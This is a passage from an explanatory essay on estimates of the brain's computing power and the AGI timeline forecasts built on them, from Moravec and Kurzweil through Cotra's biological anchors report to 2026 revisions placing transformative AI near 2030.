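One weakness of the estimate is the multiplier used to scale from the retina to the whole brain. The brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume, but perhaps only 1,000 times as many neurons and up to a million times as many synapses, so the estimate ranges from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ depending on which measure is used. The retina is also unrepresentative of the rest of the brain, since it is highly specialized, probably learns less, and passes signals mostly in one direction.

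Another weakness is that the retina does more than Moravec's programs did. It anticipates motion, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to enormous changes in brightness. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the output of retinal cells. Carlsmith calculates that two of these networks use about 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, whereas Moravec allowed 1,000. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

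These higher figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests. The researchers wanted accurate predictions and had little reason to limit computation, so their networks may be much larger than necessary. Reproducing every spike is also harder than reporting what is in the image.

The visual cortex, which processes images further, is a worse basis for an estimate. An efficient image classifier of 2019 needed about 10⁹ FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. But nobody knows what share of the brain does this task. If it is a thousandth, the whole brain would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, and if it is a millionth, 10¹⁶. In one study of the first visual area in monkeys, much of the neurons' activity reflected something other than the picture on the screen, which explained more than 15 percent of the variation in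 firing for only about half of them.

### Energy and traffic

The limit method asks how much computation the brain could do at the very most. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

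If each FLOP erases at least one bit, that is also the limit in FLOP/s. The philosopher and neuroscientist Anders Sandberg assumed less than half as much energy per bit and got about 2 × 10²². The brain is probably far below this limit. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum. Dividing the limit by those factors gives about 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, close to the mechanistic range. This calculation is crude, but it doesn't require assuming how many FLOP a spike is equivalent to.

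The method has a gap in the step from bits to FLOP. A digital computer can need a great many operations to imitate a physical process that takes the brain little energy, so a simulation might need more operations than the brain erases bits.

The communication method starts from the idea that moving information is often harder than doing arithmetic on it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated that the brain's signals cross 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections per second. The few supercomputers it looked at managed about 1.7 billion such crossings per second for every 10¹² FLOP/s. A computer that matched the brain's rate would therefore typically perform between 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But this ratio depends on how people chose to design computers, and the brain may not share it. Carlsmith didn't vet these estimates and included the method mainly to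 encourage further work.

### How Dettmers reached 10²¹

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated the brain's computing power at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith lists among the high estimates. Dettmers used this figure to argue that superhuman AI was unlikely this century. His estimate works out to about 12 billion FLOP/s per neuron, compared with about 10,000 for Carlsmith's best guess.

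Much of the gap comes from the dendrites. In the simplest models, these branches only carry signals to the cell body. In real neurons, a branch can also produce spikes, which spread to neighboring branches and change how they respond. Dettmers compared a single neuron to a small convolutional network with several stages of processing. He regarded his figure as a lower bound because it left out the work of proteins and genes.

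Another part of the million-fold difference comes from the average firing rate, which Dettmers put at 200 spikes per second and Carlsmith at 0.1 to 1. If that rate multiplies everything else, it accounts for a factor of 200 to 2,000. The high firing rate is the weaker half of Dettmers's case, because by Lennie's figures even 13 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the entire body uses.

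The dendrites are harder to dismiss, because a 2017 study of living rats found five to ten times as many spikes there as in the cell bodies, which suggests that these branches do something important. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and now runs Anthropic, argued that the cell's shape limits how much arithmetic it takes to capture what they do. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up and applying one nonlinear function takes about 1,010 FLOP, if the function takes 10. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each of which applies its own function before passing on the result, the total rises only to 1,120. Since a tree can't have more junctions than inputs, even the most elaborate version needs only about 11 times as many FLOP as the simple one.

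This argument is weaker than it looks because it compares two models that both process every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's estimate counts computation only when a spike arrives. If the branches need updating every millisecond, having 100 or 1,000 of them per neuron could raise that estimate by about the same factor. Carlsmith acknowledges this and says dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions take.

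The study of a simulated rat neuron described in the previous section supports the higher figure. The network that imitated the cell needed about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or roughly 2 × 10²¹ for a whole brain of such cells, close to Dettmers's result. But the amount of computing needed to predict a system doesn't show that the system can do that much computing itself. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but that doesn't mean a hurricane could do a supercomputer's work.

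The energy limit is a better reason to doubt Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s. If the brain did the equivalent of that many operations, and each one erased a bit, its energy efficiency would be within a factor of seven of the physical limit. Synapses and cells seem to be at least 100,000 times less efficient than the limit allows. The estimate may still be fair for simulating a brain's cells in detail, but it is probably far too high for matching what a brain can do.

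If computers double in speed every 18 months, using Dettmers's figure instead of Carlsmith's delays the predicted date by 30 years.

### Good and Moravec

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking, was among the first to give a date. In 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, in about 1993. Such a machine would go beyond AGI, and the date was badly wrong. In 1993 a personal computer performed about 10 million instructions per second, according to figures Bostrom quotes. Moravec thought that matching a single retina took a hundred times as many.

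Moravec's forecasts are more useful, because he revised them for 25 years and later described how they had changed. In the early 1970s he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹² switching operations per second. Moravec recalls that colleagues thought this horribly pessimistic, because the computers available to AI researchers did about 10⁶. In 1974 he calculated that a project on the scale of the Apollo program could reach the brain's speed in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by wiring together a million single-chip computers. By the end of the decade it was clear that no such project was coming, and he expected a supercomputer with the necessary power in about 20 years.

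Moravec made the retina calculation for his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. Carlsmith's review gives the book's figure as 10¹⁴, but Moravec remembers it as 10¹³, because he scaled up by the number of neurons. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. For his 1998 book, *Robot*, he scaled up by volume instead, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the figure to 10¹⁴. Computing costs had also begun to fall faster, so he now expected a $1,000 machine to reach the new figure by about 2030.

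The date depends on how quickly computers were improving, and Moravec's evidence on that was mixed. They had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. An AI researcher's computer in 1998 did about 5 × 10⁸ instructions per second, 17.6 doublings short of 10¹⁴. That gives

- 2016, if capacity doubles every 12 months
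- 2024, if it doubles every 18 months
- 2033, if it doubles every two years.

His published forecast, that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s, fits the middle rate.

None of these dates is a prediction of AGI, although people often quote them as if they were. Moravec suggested that machines would be able to interact as intelligently as any human on any subject within about half a century of 1998. He therefore allowed about 20 years between cheap hardware and human-level ability.

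Moravec also checked his figure for the brain against computer chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's speed was equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, or a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But no independent evidence supported that fraction, and phones now play better chess than Kasparov did with far less computation than Deep Blue used. The computing that one program needs to match a person at a task may be much more than the task requires.

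### Kurzweil, Bostrom and Legg

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, did the most to popularize this kind of forecast. In 1999 he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 trillion connections each performing 200 per second. With computers doubling in power every year, he expected a $1,000 machine to match this by about 2020, and AI to be as intelligent as a human by about 2030.

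Kurzweil's predicted hardware did not arrive on time. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100 gave about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000 in 2020, so $1,000 bought 10¹³, 2,000 times less than Kurzweil predicted. Gaming cards gave more computing per dollar but still fell short by a factor of hundreds. However, his brain figure was probably also too high, because a synapse receives at most about one spike per second, not 200. Correcting this lowers his figure to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. The two errors roughly cancel out, so a $1,000 machine may have matched a brain by 2020, at about a thousandth of the speed he had predicted.

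Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used two estimates of the brain's computing power in his writing on superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The lower estimate was Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second. The upper one assumed 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and he rounded the product to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, so its speed would have to double six times to reach the lower estimate and sixteen times to reach the upper one. Assuming a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years for access to such machines.

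He was right about both. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ in 2005, and Japan's Fugaku had about 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2020.

Bostrom's predictions about software were less accurate. He expected the software to come from neuroscience, and made what he called a wild guess that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to make this possible by 2012. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard way of training a network, would work for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train networks with millions of units, and they managed this without learning how the brain learns. As of 2020, no simulation behaved like a real roundworm across a wide range of conditions, even though the worm has only 302 neurons and scientists had mapped their connections by 1986.

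Bostrom's essay made a case for superintelligence by 2033, but in a 2008 postscript he put the probability of that at less than 50 percent.

Around 2010, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his probability distribution. He considered the growth of computing, but didn't tie his forecast to when a machine would match a brain's computing power.

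### Which dates held

The hardware forecasts did well on the whole:

| Forecast | Brain figure (operations per second) | Machine | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10¹² | supercomputer | late 1990s | by 1997 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 | before 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s | by 2022 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | about 2020 | not yet |
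| Bostrom, 1998 (lower) | 10¹⁴ | fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 (upper) | 10¹⁷ | fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | by 2020 |

The 2022 entry refers to Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost $1,599, or about $900 in 1998 money, and performed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second. The comparison slightly favors the card, because the price doesn't include the rest of the computer and the card reaches that speed only on the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use, while Moravec counted general-purpose instructions.

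Moravec's forecasts of computer power were more reliable than his estimates of the brain's. He raised his brain estimate tenfold with each revision, from 10¹² to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, which pushed back the date when computers would match it, even though hardware improved as he had predicted. By his first estimate, a supercomputer already had the power of a human brain in 1997.

Good's date for AGI is the only one that has clearly proved wrong. The year Legg considered most likely has passed, but his average is still two years away, and OpenAI's president thinks AGI has already arrived. Kurzweil's date is about three years away, and Moravec's is more than twenty years away.

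The delay between hardware and ability depends on which machine we count from. A supercomputer reached Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ in 2005, 21 years before a leading company's president said the company had built AGI. Moravec expected ability to follow cheap hardware rather than supercomputers, since nobody would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He pointed out that AI programs ran on computers of about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, while the most powerful machines became far faster. If we count from the $1,000 machine of 2022, the delay is four years, much less than the 20 or so he allowed.

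Today's models offer another way to look at it. Kimi K3, the large open model from the previous section, uses 104 billion parameters for each token, at about 2 FLOP per parameter. If it produces 50 tokens a second, it runs at

2 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 50 ≈ 10¹³ FLOP/s.

That is the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range and a hundredth of his best guess. K3 does a good deal of skilled work, but it can't do everything a person can, so this figure isn't a measure of what AGI needs. Computers had reached the speed required to run K3 by 2003, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. Nobody at the time had a trained network worth running on them, or nearly enough computing power to train one.

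## How did the biological anchors model arrive at about 2050?

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom said little about how much computation it would take to find a program worth running on a computer as fast as a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, made the first thorough public attempt to estimate this. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI, is more than 200 pages long with its appendices. It became very influential. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt 2023) cites a survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common basis for people's views on when transformative AI will arrive, after their own reasoning.

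Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25. As a proxy for its arrival, she estimated when someone could afford to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies were at work. In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, she said the real date could be earlier if several specialized systems together did the job first, or later if developers had the computing power but lacked the data or training environments.

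### The structure of the model

The forecast combines four quantities:

- R, the FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020
- A, the number of times by which better methods have reduced that requirement since 2020
- P, the FLOP that one dollar buys
- S, the most that anyone will spend on one training run

A transformative model becomes affordable in the first year in which S × P × A is at least R.

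In 2020, Cotra could project A, P and S from past data, but not R, because nobody had ever trained a transformative model. She spent most of her effort estimating R, using six biological quantities, which she called anchors, as guides. Four start from how much computation a brain does per second. The other two, the lifetime and evolution anchors, start from the total computation that went into producing an intelligent adult. Cotra told Filan that the resulting estimates of R span about 22 orders of magnitude.

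To estimate the model's size, she multiplied Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, by ten, because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. An eye, for example, has the equivalent of many more megapixels than a camera and takes far less energy to make. She didn't add more because a transformative model might not need every ability a person has. Her figure is 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*, the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time.

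To convert that estimate into a number of parameters, Cotra looked at existing networks, which perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. A model that matched human speech and reaction times would run somewhere between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That is within the range of estimates for the number of synapses in the brain, and about a hundred times as many parameters as Kimi K3 has.

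Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra estimated, from theory and from experiments on existing networks, that the number of examples grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. The total is then

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of examples.

### Horizon length

Horizon length is the amount of experience a model goes through before it gets feedback on one training example. A model that learns to predict the next word gets a correction after every word, so its horizon is about a second or less. If a customer service model learns from the rating a caller gives at the end, its horizon could be as long as the call, perhaps a few minutes. If a model spent the equivalent of two years writing a novel before an editor graded it, its horizon would be two years.

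Since the model has to run for the whole horizon to get through one example, the cost of training rises in direct proportion. Cotra worked through the case of a model that learns to play unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. It takes a person an hour or more to get good at a new game, so she set the horizon at 3,600 seconds. She assumed 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, about a tenth of a mouse's brain by her estimates. The sum is

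- examples: 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰
- training: 6.5 × 10¹⁰ × 3,600 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This would have cost about $230 million at the 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar she assumed for 2020. If feedback came every second instead of every hour, the same model would have cost $65,000.

Cotra expected long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Standard training methods were far less efficient. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of the computer game StarCraft, while human professionals train for a few years. Researchers might solve this by training a model to be a good learner, but then each training example would be an entire episode of learning something, which could last months. Evolution seems to have produced animals that learn well by selecting among them over generations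 of months or years, so Cotra thought it natural to start from a horizon of about that length.

She also saw several ways to shorten it. People can reward immediate steps that will pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can get through a long task by combining short steps of reasoning, and skills it has learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20, and it still beat people because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy. Much of this has since become common. Today's language models first learn by predicting the next word, then work through long problems by writing out short steps.

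Most real training would mix short and long examples, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose a share q of the examples has a horizon of one second, the same share of the remainder has ten seconds, and so on in factors of ten, with all the examples left at the end having a billion seconds. The average horizon is then 4.4 years if q is 0.2 but only 15 minutes if q is 0.8, which changes the compute needed for training by a factor of 150,000. Nobody knows what q should be, and Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

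She dealt with it by splitting the range into three anchors, called the neural network anchors:

- short horizon: 1 second to 17 minutes, with a midpoint of 32 seconds
- medium horizon: 17 minutes to 12 days, with a midpoint of about nine hours
- long horizon: 12 days to 32 years, with a midpoint of about a year.

A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples by the rule above. Multiplying that number by 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and by each of the three midpoints gives roughly 2 × 10³², 2 × 10³⁵ and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and her medians were lower, at 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸.

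She regarded the long horizon as the naive default but gave it only 15 percent of the weight, because she expected some of the shortcuts to work. She gave the medium horizon 30 percent and the short one 20 percent.

### The genome anchor

The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information, and the brain's synapses could hold hundreds of thousands of times more. Evolution searched among these compact genomes, each of which can grow into a large brain, rather than among all possible brains. Perhaps AI researchers could do something similar. For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-like computation of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one to 32 years, but reduced the number of parameters to 750 million. The median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, and she gave this anchor a weight of 10 percent.

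Cotra doubted that anyone could build such a network soon. Each parameter would have to take part in more than ten million operations per second, compared with about 30 in her other estimates, and researchers would need to know a great deal about how genes build a brain. The video game example also counts against the idea. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so the game-learning model would have 750 million parameters. Training it on one hour-long example per parameter would cost less than $3 million, yet nobody had managed to do so, despite various attempts. She found the genome more useful as a hint about how much of an ordinary network's training needs a long horizon.

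### The lifetime anchor

A person takes about 32 years, or a billion seconds, to reach full productivity. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain's computation over that time comes to

10⁹ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers have long since passed this total. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to a 2022 explanation of Cotra's model by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. A data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips could do the 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours, using 8-bit arithmetic at a third of the chips' top speed.

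PaLM didn't transform the economy, so a human lifetime's worth of computation wasn't enough with the methods of the time. One reason is that networks learn less from each example than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. A network also starts from scratch, whereas children have a head start and may be born with some grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language. The figure of 10²⁴ doesn't include any computation evolution needed to produce that head start.

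Cotra already knew most of this in 2020 and set the lifetime anchor's median at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than 10²⁴. She did so partly for the reasons above and partly because human-made things tend to be 1,000 to 100,000 times more expensive to make than their natural counterparts. She also adjusted all the anchors to account for existing models. The largest training run of 2019, AlphaStar's, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around a million dollars. If a little more money would have bought a transformative model, some company would probably have spent it. So she ruled out everything below 10²³ and reduced the probability of everything between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's distribution and about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's, which moved the lifetime anchor's median to about 10²⁸. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

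PaLM's passing 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore little evidence for or against the anchor in the form she used. The 100,000 chips would take 11 weeks to reach 10²⁷ FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁸, so developers are only now becoming able to test it. The raw total is also uncertain. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain gives a lifetime total between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, and AlphaStar had passed the bottom of that range by 2019.

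### The evolution anchor

The highest of the six estimates is the computation of every animal nervous system since neurons first appeared. Cotra multiplied three rough figures:

- time since the first neurons: 10¹⁶ seconds
- animals alive at any moment: 10²¹
- computation per animal: 10⁴ FLOP/s

The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The figures for animals are based on nematodes, a group of tiny worms. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses. One nematode does about a hundred-billionth as much computation as a person, but more than a hundred billion nematodes are alive for every human, so all nematodes together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, slightly more than all of humanity. Humans have been numerous only recently, while tiny animals have probably been about as common as they are now for hundreds of millions of years, so the average ancestor, weighted by time, was something like a worm.

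If machine learning is at least as efficient as natural selection, this total of 10⁴¹ FLOP should be enough to produce intelligence. It is probably far more than necessary. Evolution ran at 10²⁵ FLOP/s, so AlphaStar's entire training was equivalent to a hundredth of a second of evolution. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest creatures with neurons. Natural selection also used far larger populations than the task required, and survival often depended on luck. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent and reserved another 10 percent for the possibility that even this much computation would fall short.

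Ahuja and Schmidt re-estimated the anchor from energy rather than from a count of worms. The researcher Ege Erdil had calculated how much computation the sunlight reaching Earth could power at the lowest energy per bit that physics allows, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰, and then with that of the whole human body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. They treated both as upper bounds, because most of nature converts energy into computation less efficiently than people do.

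These bounds don't follow from the total amount of sunlight, however. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts. At that efficiency, 10¹⁶ seconds of sunlight could power almost 10⁴⁷ FLOP, more than a million times the larger bound. The bounds hold only if less than a millionth of the light powers nervous systems. That could be about right, since plants capture little of the light and animals eat only some of the plants, but the fraction would have to be estimated separately.

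Other critics have pointed out that rerunning evolution also means simulating a world for the animals to live in. Ahuja and Schmidt list estimates of what this would add, from a negligible 10²⁸ FLOP or so to 10⁶⁰ for a molecule-by-molecule simulation of the whole Earth. Erdil suggested raising the total by up to a factor of a million because Earth's history may have been unusually lucky. Anyone doing this calculation must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. These adjustments don't change the forecast for the next few decades much, because 10⁴¹ FLOP is already far out of reach.

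### The weights

Cotra acknowledged that her weights are judgments. Each weight is her probability that the minimum compute needed is close to that anchor's estimate.

| Anchor | Based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
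| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | computation of all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | more than evolution used | | 10% |

The three anchors that require the least compute account for 35 percent of the probability, and half of the medium-horizon anchor adds another 15. The overall median is therefore near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about a hundred billion times the compute used to train GPT-3.

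### From FLOP to a year

Cotra made these assumptions about the other three quantities, most of which Epoch AI summarizes:

- Better methods halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- The price of computation halves every two and a half years, until it has fallen about a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, until it reaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. Megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project were her precedent for that ceiling.

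Cotra deliberately assumed that methods would improve more slowly than the available measurements suggested. Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI had found that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra reasoned that researchers could work directly on that benchmark, whereas nobody could optimize for a transformative task that no model could yet do. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this component than on any other. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) identifies it as the model's worst error.

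A simplified version of the calculation shows where the date comes from. Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. Reaching 3 × 10³⁴ takes another 26 doublings. If methods improve twofold every three years, then

- from 2025 to 2042, spending, prices and methods together give 1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/3 ≈ 1.23 doublings a year, or about 21 in all
- around 2042, spending reaches 1 percent of GDP and can then grow only as fast as the economy, which leaves about 0.78 doublings a year
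- the last five doublings take six or seven more years, to about 2049.

The full model gave a similar date. Epoch AI reports a probability of 10 percent by 2031, 47 percent by 2050, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary for general readers, puts the median at about 2055, with a probability of more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 80 percent by 2100. The middle half of the distribution covers several decades, so the difference in medians hardly matters.

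The probability rises slowly late in the century because spending and computing prices both reach the limits Cotra set. By 2100, 1 percent of American GDP would be around $2 trillion if the economy grew 3 percent a year. At the lowest price she allowed, that would buy about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, which would be enough for the evolution anchor only if methods had improved about 50,000-fold. She also assumed that if even the evolution anchor was too low, transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century.

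Cotra expected the curve to overstate the chances in the first few years, since regulation or some other obstacle could hold developers back even if they could afford the compute. She thought it would understate them in the long run, because researchers would have time to find approaches that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

### Cotra's revision

Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median for transformative AI to 2040. She now gave a 15 percent chance of it by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 (up from 15 percent in her earlier forecast) and 60 percent by 2050.

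The most important change was to her view of what a transformative model had to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because this would speed up progress until better systems could do the rest. Programming seemed easier to learn than most research, because there is a huge amount of code to train on and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code. A model for this purpose might not need to learn new skills efficiently, so she put more weight on short horizons. She also added the possibility of scaling up a language model to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of only one second.

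Cotra had also underestimated by almost a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. In the simplified calculation above, correcting this makes the date less than three years earlier. Moving from the middle of the medium horizon to the middle of the short one cuts the required computation a thousandfold, which makes the date about eight years earlier at the same rate. Her change of mind about the task probably moved the date more than any new measurement did.

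One discovery pushed Cotra's estimate toward a later date. She had assumed that the amount of training data a model needs grows more slowly than its number of parameters, but the Chinchilla experiments showed otherwise. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about nine times as much data as her formula gives, so training it takes more computation. Some readers of the two-year update found it strange that a more efficient way of training should delay transformative AI. It does so only because Cotra's method fixes the number of parameters in advance, based on the size of the brain. If the method fixed the required level of performance instead, the same experiments would imply that transformative AI will come sooner.

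## Why does the same model now give a date near 2030?

In February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's forecast in a post titled *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks she was right about almost everything except the date. AI improved through ever larger training runs, as she expected, and companies built the enormous data centers they required. But effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, grew several times faster than she had assumed. Alexander argues that her kind of model gives a date of about 2030 instead of the 2050s when it uses the measured growth rates.

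He took the measurements from John Crox, who in 2025 updated a model that the researcher Tom Davidson had published in 2023 as a successor to Cotra's. Crox got most of the measurements from Epoch AI.

### Assumed and measured growth

Each figure in the table is a yearly multiple, so 1.41 means growth of 41 percent a year. Cotra's column converts the doubling and halving times she assumed into yearly growth.

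| | Cotra | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.41 | about 2.5, including longer runs |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | 1 (left out) | counted under spending |
| Physical compute (product of the above) | 1.87 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 10.7 |

Alexander counts longer runs separately from spending on chips, and on that basis he finds Cotra fairly close on both spending and price.

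He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. That seems to be a slip, since 3.6 is the measured growth of physical compute alone. Cotra's assumptions multiply to 2.4, and Davidson's model started at about 2.5.

To see what the difference does to the date, suppose that AGI needs a trillion times (twelve orders of magnitude) more effective compute than the largest model of 2020 had. The wait is 12 ÷ log₁₀(growth) years:

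- at 2.4 times a year, about 32 years, which gives 2052
- at 3.6 times a year, about 22 years, which gives 2042
- at 10.7 times a year, about 12 years, which gives 2032.

This simplification ignores the limits that Cotra put on spending and prices. It also applies one rate to the whole period, which is a little unfair to her. She expected $1 billion to buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, about 1,250 times GPT-3's training compute, which implies growth of 4.2 times a year from 2020. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Cotra was therefore close on physical compute up to 2025, and 1.87 is the slower rate she expected afterward.

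Company spending doesn't show the slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a November 2026 finding that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how fast training runs are growing.

### What Crox changed in Davidson's model

Davidson's central estimate was that automating all of the world's work takes about a million times more effective compute than automating 1 percent of it. He weighted tasks by what people earned from them in 2020, and counted a task as automatable if organizations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making this a priority. He based the millionfold figure on several considerations, including how animals' behavior changes with brain size. He estimated that full automation would require 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 methods.

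His main addition to Cotra's approach was feedback. As AI takes over research tasks, chips and methods improve faster, which brings better AI sooner. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The version Crox worked with gave about 2040 for full automation.

Crox raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, slightly more than Alexander's figure. This change alone brought the date forward only to late 2034.

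The rest came from a change that Alexander doesn't discuss. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, and that they had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Combined with Davidson's millionfold gap, this puts full automation at 2 × 10³² FLOP, a five-thousandth of the original requirement. With both changes the model gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for growth to slow, because by about 2030 each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers to keep up the pace. He ended with three scenarios, and 2030 is their average:

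- aggressive: 2026
- central: 2027 or 2028
- conservative: 2035.

The 2.5 percent figure is uncertain. Crox thought anything between 1 and 10 percent was defensible, and the aggressive scenario uses 10 percent. In that scenario, AI can do every task by the end of 2026, which now looks wrong. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

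### Where 30 percent came from

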